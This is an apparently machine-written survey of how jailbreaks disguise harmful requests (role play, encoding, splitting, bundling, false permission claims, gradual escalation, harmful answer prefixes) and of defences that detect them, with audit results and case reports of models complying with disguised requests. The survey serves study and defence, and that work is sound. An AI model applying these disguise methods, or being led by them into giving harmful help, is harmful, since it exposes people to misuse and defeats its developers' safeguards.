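# Jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as benign, and defences that detect them while the model is answering

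## Token probabilities, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks hide the harmful purpose inside a harmless-looking task, such as a story or a puzzle. Others add an optimised suffix, a string that a search program finds, to an openly harmful request. These strings are often unreadable and do not disguise the request. Because a disguised request can look like an ordinary one, several research groups have looked for signs of it in the probabilities that the model computes while answering. If the signs are there, a defence can intervene before the answer does any harm.

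### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step of an answer the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores, or logits, can be positive or negative and have no natural unit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a positive setting called the temperature, then

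$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. The result is the token distribution, which gives a probability for every possible next token at that step. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is 2.89 higher than another's is about 18 times as probable, because $e^{2.89} \approx 18$.

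Temperature sharpens or flattens the probability distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens. Suppose a vocabulary of three tokens has probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they become roughly 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and at temperature 0.5 the first token's probability rises above 0.99. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" in practice means always picking that token.

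Decoding is the loop that turns these distributions into text. The software picks a token, appends it to what is already there, runs the longer text through the model and gets a new distribution, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

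Each token a model chooses affects the probabilities of all later tokens. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, because texts that open that way usually do.

Researchers boil a token distribution down to a single number in two main ways. First-token confidence is the probability of the likeliest first token of the answer. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the options:

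$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain. It is about 0.57 bits when three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. It rises to about 1.57 bits when the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, close to the maximum for three tokens ($\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$).

Entropy usually falls as first-token confidence rises, but the same confidence can occur with different entropies. If the top token has probability 0.40 and sixty others share the rest equally, first-token confidence is still 0.40 but entropy rises to about 4.5 bits. Entropy also depends on temperature (the 0.57 bits above become 1.2 at temperature 2), so values from different temperatures are not comparable. Neither number measures meaning. If "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" each have probability 0.5 and both lead to a refusal, the entropy is 1 bit even though a refusal is certain.

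### Safety training and the first few tokens

Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, including harmful material. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and the part aimed at refusals is called safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, and direct preference optimisation raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

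Safety training turned out to change surprisingly little of a model's answer. The classic evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now several generations old. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma. Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then took the base models, which had no safety training, and started their answers with a few words of refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. Base models can already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to add the opening.

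To see what safety training had changed, Qi and colleagues compared the token distributions of each safety-trained model and its base model at every position of a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two distributions $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as they differ. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. As a result, when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the safety-trained Llama-2 went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none without those tokens.

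A further experiment comes closer to showing causation. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the distributions of the first five tokens near their original values and constrained later tokens only loosely, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

Training on whole refusals changes only their beginnings, partly because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Driving the first factor to zero makes the product zero, even if the second factor stays as high as it was. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data never penalises this shortcut, because people do not write examples in which someone begins to help with a crime and then refuses, and a model that always opens with a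 refusal never generates such examples for itself.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why supervised fine-tuning on refusals mostly changes how a model begins them. The push on the logit of the correct token is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so a token at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 and a token at 0.95 gets 0.05. The opening of a refusal gets the larger pushes because a base model gives it a much lower probability than the words that follow. The paper proves a version of this under the assumption that later tokens become almost certain, but its measurements support a weaker claim. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, then levelled off around 0.5. That is high for open-ended prose but well short of certainty.

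*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because of their position. They influence every later prediction, whereas a late token contributes only to its own. The two accounts differ on what should happen when a surprising token comes late. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning implies that the model would learn from it readily, and a remedy that Qi and colleagues tried partly supports this. They trained Llama-2 on 256 artificial examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token harmful opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a forty-token one, with little loss of quality in ordinary answers.

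Later work has found the same pattern in newer models and shown that the remedy is incomplete. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that beginning the answer with 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Models given the deeper training that Qi and colleagues had proposed refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens, so the training had mostly delayed the failure.

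Two training methods from 2026 extend the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimisation between positions 20 and 100. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before it replies, and the effect of training spreads over that assessment and peaks near the decision at its end. Both methods show that the concentration on early tokens results from current training practice and is not inevitable. However, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists genuinely deep safety training as an open challenge.

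Reasoning models have time to reconsider because they generate a long stretch of "thinking" before the answer, but whether they will refuse can often be predicted from the first thinking token. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open models. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at that token, meaning the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits. The classifier separated eventual refusals from eventual compliance with an AUC (a measure of ranking quality, defined below) of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking.

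In one control in that study, a classifier that saw only the identity of the answer's first token did little better than guessing. This result doesn't show how much the full distribution over first tokens reveals, because a single sampled token carries little of the information in that distribution.

### Two explanations of jailbreaks

The early-token pattern explains why a refusal is easy to bypass, but not why disguising a harmful request would bypass it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation, which proposes two causes.

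Wei and colleagues called the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreak can set up the request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing an implausible continuation. To check this, they kept the harmful request but replaced an instruction that favoured compliance with a neutral one, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

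The second cause, *mismatched generalization*, arises because a model learns its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text but its refusals from a much smaller one. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form that safety training never covered, such as an encoding, and respond as it would to any other task. Wei and colleagues expected larger models to make this worse unless safety training also broadened, because more capable models understand more unusual forms. They also argued that scale could not resolve competing objectives, because that conflict comes from what developers train for.

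Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. This shows that the ideas are useful for designing attacks, but does not show that they fully explain why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis about failures whose specific reasons remain "insufficiently understood".

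Newer results fit the coverage explanation fairly well. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran 19 attacks against six models. Well-known prompts that assign the model a fixed persona almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. They did worse than asking outright, which Luo and Han think is probably because developers have since trained against them. The most successful disguise worked on 98% of harmful goals with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the disguises had 36 tries per goal and the personas only five.

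The two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues identify suggest opposite predictions about token probabilities, although they did not make these predictions themselves. If a jailbreak works by setting objectives against each other, refusal and compliance should both have substantial probability at the start of the answer, and entropy should be high. If it works because safety training never covered that form of request, the model may answer as it would any other request, with nothing unusual in its token probabilities. A real attack can combine both causes, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether it should raise entropy.

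### Where a defence can act

Once a model is in use, a defence can act on the prompt, during decoding or on the finished answer. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, sorts them this way. Luo and Han use six stages, because they distinguish blocking a prompt from rewriting it and blocking an answer from revising it, and count training as a separate stage.

Checking the prompt takes little computation, and if the prompt is blocked, the model doesn't have to generate an answer. However, the check can use only the prompt, which is what a disguise alters. Checking the finished answer provides the most evidence, because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful content in some form. But Zhang and colleagues note that if the service shows text to the user as the model produces it, the harm may already have happened by the time the check is complete.

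*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) replaced the hard-to-define concept of harm with a simple rule that the model must never output the word "purple". Models fine-tuned to obey the rule did so on up to 100% of ordinary prompts, but on at most 3.5% once attackers added optimised suffixes. Defences that altered or screened the prompt also failed against attackers who knew about them, while a filter on the output worked. The test favoured the output filter, because a program can detect the word "purple" perfectly but no program can detect harm perfectly. The result still suggests that a defence benefits from checking what the model produces.

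Defences during decoding come between the other two. They can use the partial answer together with token distributions and sometimes hidden states. This data is available to the company that runs the model, but not to customers who receive only text.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Four measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer | 30 harmful answers from 100 attempts: 30% |
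| True-positive rate | Share of attacks that a detector flags | 80 flags on 100 attacks: 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless requests that a detector flags | 6 flags on 200 harmless requests: 3% |
| AUC | Chance that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless request | The attack scores higher in 85 of 100 random pairs: 0.85 |

The attack success rate causes the most trouble of these measures, though it looks the simplest, because it depends on how many tries each request gets. When Luo and Han gave undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, 58% got a harmful answer within five tries and 98% within eighty. The rate also depends on the judge, usually another language model, that decides which answers count as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published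 comparisons of such rates compare different quantities. A drop within one study, with attacks, tries and judge held fixed, is much more informative than a gap between two studies.

Kim and colleagues point out that a defence has to withstand every attack, so its success against any one attack is only an upper limit on its strength.

The true-positive and false-positive rates need to be read together, because most detectors produce a score and flag whatever passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random attack above a random benign request.

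An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank cases in the wrong order. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for medical researchers, treats a value below 0.5 as a mistake in setting up the test, which reversing the score's direction will fix. With jailbreak detectors, it may instead reflect how the model responds to attacks. If a researcher assumes that attacks leave a model uncertain and gets an AUC of 0.2, the attacks in that experiment tended to leave the model *more* certain than harmless requests did. Reversing the score would turn 0.2 into 0.8, but this helps only if the direction stays the same. If a signal gives 0.8 on one model and 0.2 on another, no single direction works for both.

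## How harmful requests are made to look benign, and why screening the prompt misses them

Every request has a goal, the task someone wants done, and a framing, the way they present it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) borrows this distinction from framing theory in psychology, which studies why people react differently to the same facts when they are worded differently. For example, a treatment with "90% survival" sounds better than one with "10% mortality". A disguised request keeps a harmful goal but changes the framing so that the model complies.

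Farzam and colleagues describe the model's choice as a weighing of considerations. A task $T$ has rewards $r_T$ and penalties $b_T$, with one number for each consideration, and the framing $F$ supplies the weights $\omega(F)$. The model complies if the weighted total exceeds a threshold $U$:

$$\omega(F)^\top (r_T - b_T) > U$$

Suppose a model assigns a net value of 2 to helpfulness and −6 to harm, and complies if their weighted sum is above 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the sum is −2 and the model refuses. If a new framing shifts the weights to 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harm, the sum becomes 1.2 and the model complies, although the task is just as harmful.

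The formula is only an analogy, since Farzam and colleagues did not measure such weights in any model. It also assumes that the model identifies the task correctly under every framing. This is plausible when a harmful request is placed inside a story, where the aim of continuing the story conflicts with the aim of refusing, a case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. It is less plausible when the request is encoded, because the penalty may not apply to a form that safety training did not cover, which they call mismatched generalization.

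An optimised suffix, by contrast, leaves the harmful goal visible. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) call a jailbreak "semantic" if it is fluent text, no less probable under a language model than ordinary writing, and contains no short stretch whose removal would neutralise it. These conditions don't perfectly match the idea of disguise, because an encoded request hides its purpose but is not fluent, and some search programs produce readable prompts.

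### Families of disguise

Surveys classify the published attacks differently. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each attack one label for its main mechanism, though several of its seven types describe how the attacker produces the prompt. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 272 studies and gave each method every label that applied. Sorting the attacks by what the disguise hides gives seven families. Each family fits one of the two explanations of jailbreaks better than the other, although Hong and colleagues caution that such labels do not establish what caused a failure.

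*Fiction and role play* attacks make the request part of a scene or give the model a character to play. This hides the fact that the answer would be just as usable outside the story. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also includes prompts that ask the model to continue a given text in this group. Competing objectives explain these attacks fairly well, because a refusal would interrupt the story the model was asked to tell.

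*Nested tasks* place the harmful request inside another job, such as a translation, a summary or a piece of code to complete, so that it looks like material to process rather than a question to answer. Hong and colleagues attribute the weakness to safety training that generalises poorly to unusual formats, which is a case of mismatched generalisation.

*Encoding or translating a request* hides its wording. Attackers can use ciphers, altered spelling or languages with little training data. Replacing sensitive terms with euphemisms is a milder form of this. Encoding and translation are the standard example of mismatched generalisation.

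*Splitting and reassembly* divides a harmful request into parts that each look innocuous. The harmful meaning appears when the model combines them. If safety training consisted mainly of complete requests, this is also a case of mismatched generalisation.

*Bundling with harmless tasks* surrounds the harmful request with legitimate ones that take up most of the prompt. Refusing the whole prompt would mean refusing work that the model should do. Wei and colleagues point out that training penalises refusals of harmless instructions, so the objective of following instructions competes with the objective of refusing harmful requests.

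Prompts that make *claims of permission or professional need* can describe the task openly while misstating who is asking or why. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* illustrates competing objectives with a harmful request presented as an educational inquiry, since a good reason for asking makes a helpful answer more valuable.

*Gradual escalation* hides where a conversation is heading, because each message is either harmless by itself or goes only slightly further than the last. It fits mismatched generalisation if developers trained refusals mainly on single messages, and Pratap and colleagues found some support for that, described below. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on screening encrypted prompts, lists attacks spread over several messages among those that existing filters handle badly.

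A disguise can also fail because the model has to understand the request to fulfil it. Hong and colleagues tested the same attacks on six models that they reached through online services, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and on five smaller open models that they ran themselves. In each group, about a fifth of all prompts got a safe answer in plain form and a harmful one after rewriting. The reverse, a harmful answer to the plain prompt and a safe one to the rewritten prompt, occurred on 20.3% of prompts for the smaller models and 4.2% for the first group. Sometimes the smaller models could not follow the rewritten request. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect limited ability, as one would expect from Wei and colleagues' second explanation.

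### Disguises in recovered prompt logs

Researchers invent most published attacks, so the literature is a poor guide to what criminals do. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people who had used AI for hacking and fraud. The logs came from computers running coding assistants and chatbots such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The users had exposed them online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

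Talos found that, most of the time, the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Owning the equipment was among the most common claims, and many users described their activity as a security competition or authorised bug hunting. Some split risky work across sessions and files, and one group worded its instructions neutrally.

The models refused inconsistently. In some conversations the model would not help without written authorisation, while in others it accepted a short assertion of ownership. One model objected only after it had provided the basic tool. Another user switched to a model without safety training after a refusal.

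These logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and nearly all concern computer crime, a field in which professionals make the same requests legitimately every day. Talos also doesn't report how often each kind of claim succeeded. Still, elaborate disguise was often unnecessary in these cases, and any screening of the prompt has a limit. A security tester and a criminal can type the same sentence about owning a server, and even a perfect reader of that sentence couldn't tell which of them was lying.

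Other disguises leave more evidence in the prompt, but a filter has to recover it. To catch an encoded request, the filter must decode it. If a request is split into parts, the filter must combine them as the main model would, and if requests escalate gradually, it also needs the earlier messages. Hong and colleagues note that external filters may miss concealed intent and also refuse harmless requests. Making filters stricter risks more of these refusals.

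### Perplexity filters

One early kind of filter avoids the question of intent and looks for improbable text. It uses perplexity, which for a prompt of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a reference model gives to the tokens in a prompt. If every token had probability 0.05, the perplexity would be 20, the same as if each token were picked at random from 20 equally likely options. If every token had probability 0.001, it would be 1,000. First-token confidence and entropy describe the answer that the main model is about to give, not the prompt.

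Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, who proposed this use of perplexity, tested it on strings from GCG, a program that finds optimised suffixes. Pratap and colleagues report that nearly 90% of the strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts are improbable too, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a second classifier on perplexity and prompt length to avoid flagging most of them. They acknowledged that their method fails on jailbreaks that people write by hand. A role-play prompt, for example, is ordinary prose and can have normal perplexity.

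### An audit of six input-side defences

Pratap and colleagues tested perplexity filtering and five other defences against harmful requests disguised in fluent text in August 2026. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3, an automated classifier, labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

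The unusual part of the design is that the researchers first wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks. From that they derived the pattern that should appear if disguised requests broke the assumption, and they fixed these predictions before looking at the results. Five of the defences faced single prompts:

| Defence | What it does with the prompt | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
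| None | Passes it on unchanged | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Alters random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote over the answers | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and screens what remains | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times with the same meaning and takes a vote | 16.0% |
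| Perplexity filtering | Flags improbable text | 11.5% |

The averages barely changed, mostly for the reasons the researchers had predicted. The mathematical guarantees of SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check hold only if the attack sits in a short stretch of text that small changes can break. A request disguised as a story is still a story after a few letters are changed. Erase-and-Check had the same 13.2% attack success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, so the harmful content was evidently not concentrated at the end. Semantic Smoothing is designed to preserve a prompt's meaning, which is the harmful part of a disguised request. Self-Denoised Smoothing asks the model to restore a damaged text, which for a role-play prompt naturally means writing the role-play again.

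The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, but this is weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would be. The records are 600 conversations, each scored at five thresholds, and all 600 come from the same 100 prompts. The result was also almost certain from the start, because Pratap and colleagues had defined the attacks they were studying as ones with ordinary perplexity. The test does show that publicly circulating jailbreaks fit that definition.

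The audit's other results are weaker than its main result. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, so almost everything in the table comes from Microsoft's Phi-4, which complied with 24%, and IBM's Granite 4.1, which complied with 56%. Pratap and colleagues emphasise that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%, and conclude that a defence can make a model less safe. That increase has a p-value of about 0.03, with no correction for the 30 model-defence pairs they compared. Phi-4's rate also fell from 24% to 11% under the perplexity filter, even though the filter's perplexity score never flagged anything. The filter's second rule, based on token ratios, may have contributed, but the drop suggests that rates can shift by more than ten points for reasons unrelated to the defence. Self-Denoised Smoothing did help Granite, whose rate fell from 56% to 28%, a change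 much less likely to be due to chance.

The sixth defence, a sequential monitor, reads the whole conversation after each message, adds up evidence of harm, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 conversations that spread a harmful request over four messages. The models gave harmful answers in 2,526 (42.1%) of them, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those. The rule for adding up evidence is provably the fastest possible under certain conditions, one of which is that the evidence rises once an attack begins. In these conversations, each message looked so harmless that the evidence hardly rose.

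The monitor also raised 523 alarms in the 3,474 conversations that did not end in a harmful answer. The researchers count these as false positives, a rate of 15.1%. But those conversations were attacks too, so some of the alarms were probably correct warnings about failed attempts. The researchers also did not run the test without the monitor, so the results cannot show how much it reduced harm.

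DeepSeek-R1 refused all the single prompts but gave harmful answers in 75.7% of the four-message conversations. The rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 34.9% for Qwen 3.6 and from zero to 5.0% for OLMo 3.1. The single prompts and the conversations differ in more than length, so the gap can't be attributed only to spreading a request over several messages. Still, refusals that a model learned on single messages evidently don't carry over reliably to conversations.

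The attackers in this audit did not know which defence they faced, and a defence that fails against such attackers is unlikely to stop those who know what they are facing. The researchers also did not measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Detecting the framing inside the model

If the wording of a prompt reveals too little, a detector can look at how the model represents it. Farzam and colleagues built a dataset, GoalFrameBench, to separate the goal of a request from its framing. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each of a set of known jailbreaks and harmless prompts in two ways, changing only the goal or only the framing. Together with goals that had no framing, this gave 6,269 prompts, from which they formed about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing.

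They then trained a small network on the hidden states of a language model, without changing the model. The network produces two lists of numbers from each hidden state. Training makes the first lists similar when two prompts share a goal, and the second lists similar when they share a framing. It also discourages overlap between the two lists and requires that the hidden state can be reconstructed from both together.

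The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It learns the typical range of framing from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags a new prompt if its framing falls too far outside that range. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so the detector should flag about 5% of harmless prompts similar to the reference set. Because the hidden states are available as soon as the model has read the prompt, the check can finish before the answer begins. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run the check.

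Farzam and colleagues tested two versions of the detector on eight open models. One reads the model's last layer, and the other reads whichever later layer best separates a set of known harmful prompts from harmless ones. The version that selects a layer classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states. The last-layer version was more accurate than JBShield on seven models but much less accurate on Llama-2 (58% against 73%).

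It is less clear how well the network separates framing from goal. The researchers measured how much of the variation in each list was due to the goal and how much to the framing. On Llama-3-8B, framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal for 18%. The gap was wider on some other models, but on this one the detector could be reacting to harmful goals nearly as much as to suspicious framings. FrameShield could still catch attacks like those in the dataset, but this could undermine the claim that it will generalise to goals it has never seen, because that claim assumes that it detects the framing.

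A detector trained on this dataset could also learn the framings' common style instead of anything general about disguise, because GPT-4.1 wrote most of them in imitation of a single family of machine-generated jailbreaks. Unusual framings can also be harmless, as when people ask for help with crime novels. Testing FrameShield on such requests would give a better idea of how often it wrongly flags harmless requests than relying on a threshold set on its own reference prompts.

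### Rebuilding the request to see what goes missing

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, proposed a check with two branches that needs only the text of the prompt. In the first branch, a language model breaks the prompt down into a structured outline, a second step rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and a third compares the rebuilt request with the original. If a prompt hides its purpose in scattered or coded pieces, the outline is likely to leave some of them out, and the rebuilt request will then be weaker or vaguer than the original. In the second branch, a model directly classifies the original prompt as safe or unsafe. DoubtProbe blocks the request if either branch flags it.

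Both branches run while the main model writes its answer, and the system holds the answer back until both have finished. Yin and colleagues measured a delay of about 5%, but they tested only five harmless and five harmful prompts.

In tests with the open model Qwen2.5-72B on nine sets of attacks, DoubtProbe cut the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 3.3%. On prompts that hide a request in code or ciphers, the rate fell from 15.2% to 0.1%. The false-positive rate was 2.2% on ordinary instructions and 1.6% on harmless requests chosen because they look suspicious. With Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen, the reduction in attack success was similar, but false positives on ordinary instructions rose to 6.8%.

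Fluent role play was the main failure. Of 390 such prompts, 42.8% succeeded without a defence and 24.9% still succeeded with DoubtProbe. Yin and colleagues also ran each branch separately, and the results show where the method stops working:

| Attack success rate | No defence | Rebuilding only | Direct check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
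| Code and cipher prompts | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |

Rebuilding the request had almost no effect by itself on role-play jailbreaks. A coherent story keeps its harmful content when it is reduced to an outline and rebuilt, so comparing the rebuilt request with the original shows nothing missing. The limited protection came mainly from asking a model whether the prompt was unsafe, and role-play prompts are designed to mislead that judgement.

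Yin and colleagues compared their defence with others, including SmoothLLM, which cut the average attack success rate to 0.4%, but only by refusing 96.4% of harmless requests. In Pratap and colleagues' audit, SmoothLLM barely reduced the success of attacks on most models. The two groups used different models and prompts, and presumably different settings, so neither result describes SmoothLLM in general. Yin and colleagues' results do show that a low attack success rate means little unless the false-positive rate is also reported.

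Yin and colleagues also tested DoubtProbe against three automated attack programs that revised their prompts in response to the defended system. The programs succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals. For the program that succeeded on 10%, the researchers had also tested a fixed set of prompts from earlier work. Of those prompts, 4.9% got through, although that test used a different rule for what counted as success.

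## Two detectors that read the first tokens of the answer

Screening a prompt with a second model takes extra computation and often fails on fluent disguises. Two detectors published in 2025 instead use the token distributions that the main model already computes at the start of its answer. Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) reduces the first distribution to one number and compares it with a threshold. Single Pass Detection (SPD) takes 250 numbers from the first five distributions and passes them to a trained classifier.

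### FJD: one number and a threshold

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, gave a Llama model ordinary conversations and two kinds of jailbreak, and found that the first token of its answer tended to be less probable when the prompt was a jailbreak. Their detector, FJD, therefore flags a prompt when the first token's probability falls below a threshold.

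Chen and colleagues expected competing objectives to lower the model's confidence in its first token. They expected mismatched generalisation to lower it too, because an unfamiliar form would make that token harder to predict. But confidence alone was unreliable on several models, so FJD makes two adjustments before applying the threshold.

One adjustment is to put a short, harmless instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the prompt. This should raise confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks, because a jailbreak's own text influences the answer so strongly that the instruction has less effect. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the input affected the first token of Vicuna 7B's answer, and found that the instruction contributed more when the prompt was harmless. The instruction asks for nothing unusual, so the service can send the answer to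 the user without generating a second one.

The other adjustment, temperature scaling, deals with models that are nearly always certain. Llama-2 often gives its first token a probability very close to 1, whether the prompt is a jailbreak or not. FJD recalculates the confidence at a different temperature, for the detector's use only. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with two imaginary prompts and a vocabulary of three tokens:

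| Logits | Top probability at temperature 1 | Top probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [10, 9, 1] | 0.731 | 0.62 |
| [10, 8, 8] | 0.787 | 0.58 |

At temperature 1 the model is more confident on the second prompt, and at temperature 2 it is more confident on the first. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.45.

To see why, write $g_i$ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of token $i$. First-token confidence is then

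$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq \max} e^{-g_i/T}}$$

Each rival token adds a term to the sum that shrinks as the gap grows. At a low temperature, only the closest rival adds much. In the example, the closest rival is one unit away for the first prompt and two units away for the second, so the second prompt gets the higher confidence. At a higher temperature, more distant rivals also add to the sum. The second prompt has two of them at moderate distance, while the first prompt's other rival is nine units away. The temperature therefore determines how much of the distribution the confidence reflects.

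Chen and colleagues argue that temperatures above 1 help because jailbreaks spread the remaining probability more evenly over the other candidate tokens. Their tuned values only partly fit this argument, since the best temperature for FJD was between 1.24 and 1.98 on four models, but 0.79 on Guanaco 13B and 0.35 on Vicuna 13B.

They also give a real case from Llama-2 7B, with the added instruction in place. FJD needs the model's confidence in its first token to be lower on a jailbreak than on a harmless prompt. At temperature 1, confidence was 0.9999777 on the harmless prompt and 0.9999807 on the jailbreak, which is the wrong order. At temperature 1.25, the order was right, with values of 0.9998197 and 0.9998046. Chen and colleagues describe jailbreaks as causing "confusion", but in this case the model was almost certain of its first token on both prompts, and a detector can still use the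 tiny difference.

### How well FJD worked

Chen and colleagues tested FJD on two sizes each of the open models Llama-2, Vicuna and Guanaco. They paired jailbreaks with equal numbers of harmless prompts from three public datasets. The jailbreaks included readable prompts generated by the program AutoDAN, a set of encoded prompts, and 28 handwritten methods that they sorted by Wei and colleagues' two causes.

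In each cell below, the first AUC is for first-token confidence with a tuned temperature but no added instruction, and the second is for the full method.

| Model | AutoDAN | Handwritten, competing objectives | Encoded | Handwritten, mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.76 → 0.94 |
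| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 → 0.80 | 0.43 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.56 → 0.79 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.89 | 0.66 → 0.95 |
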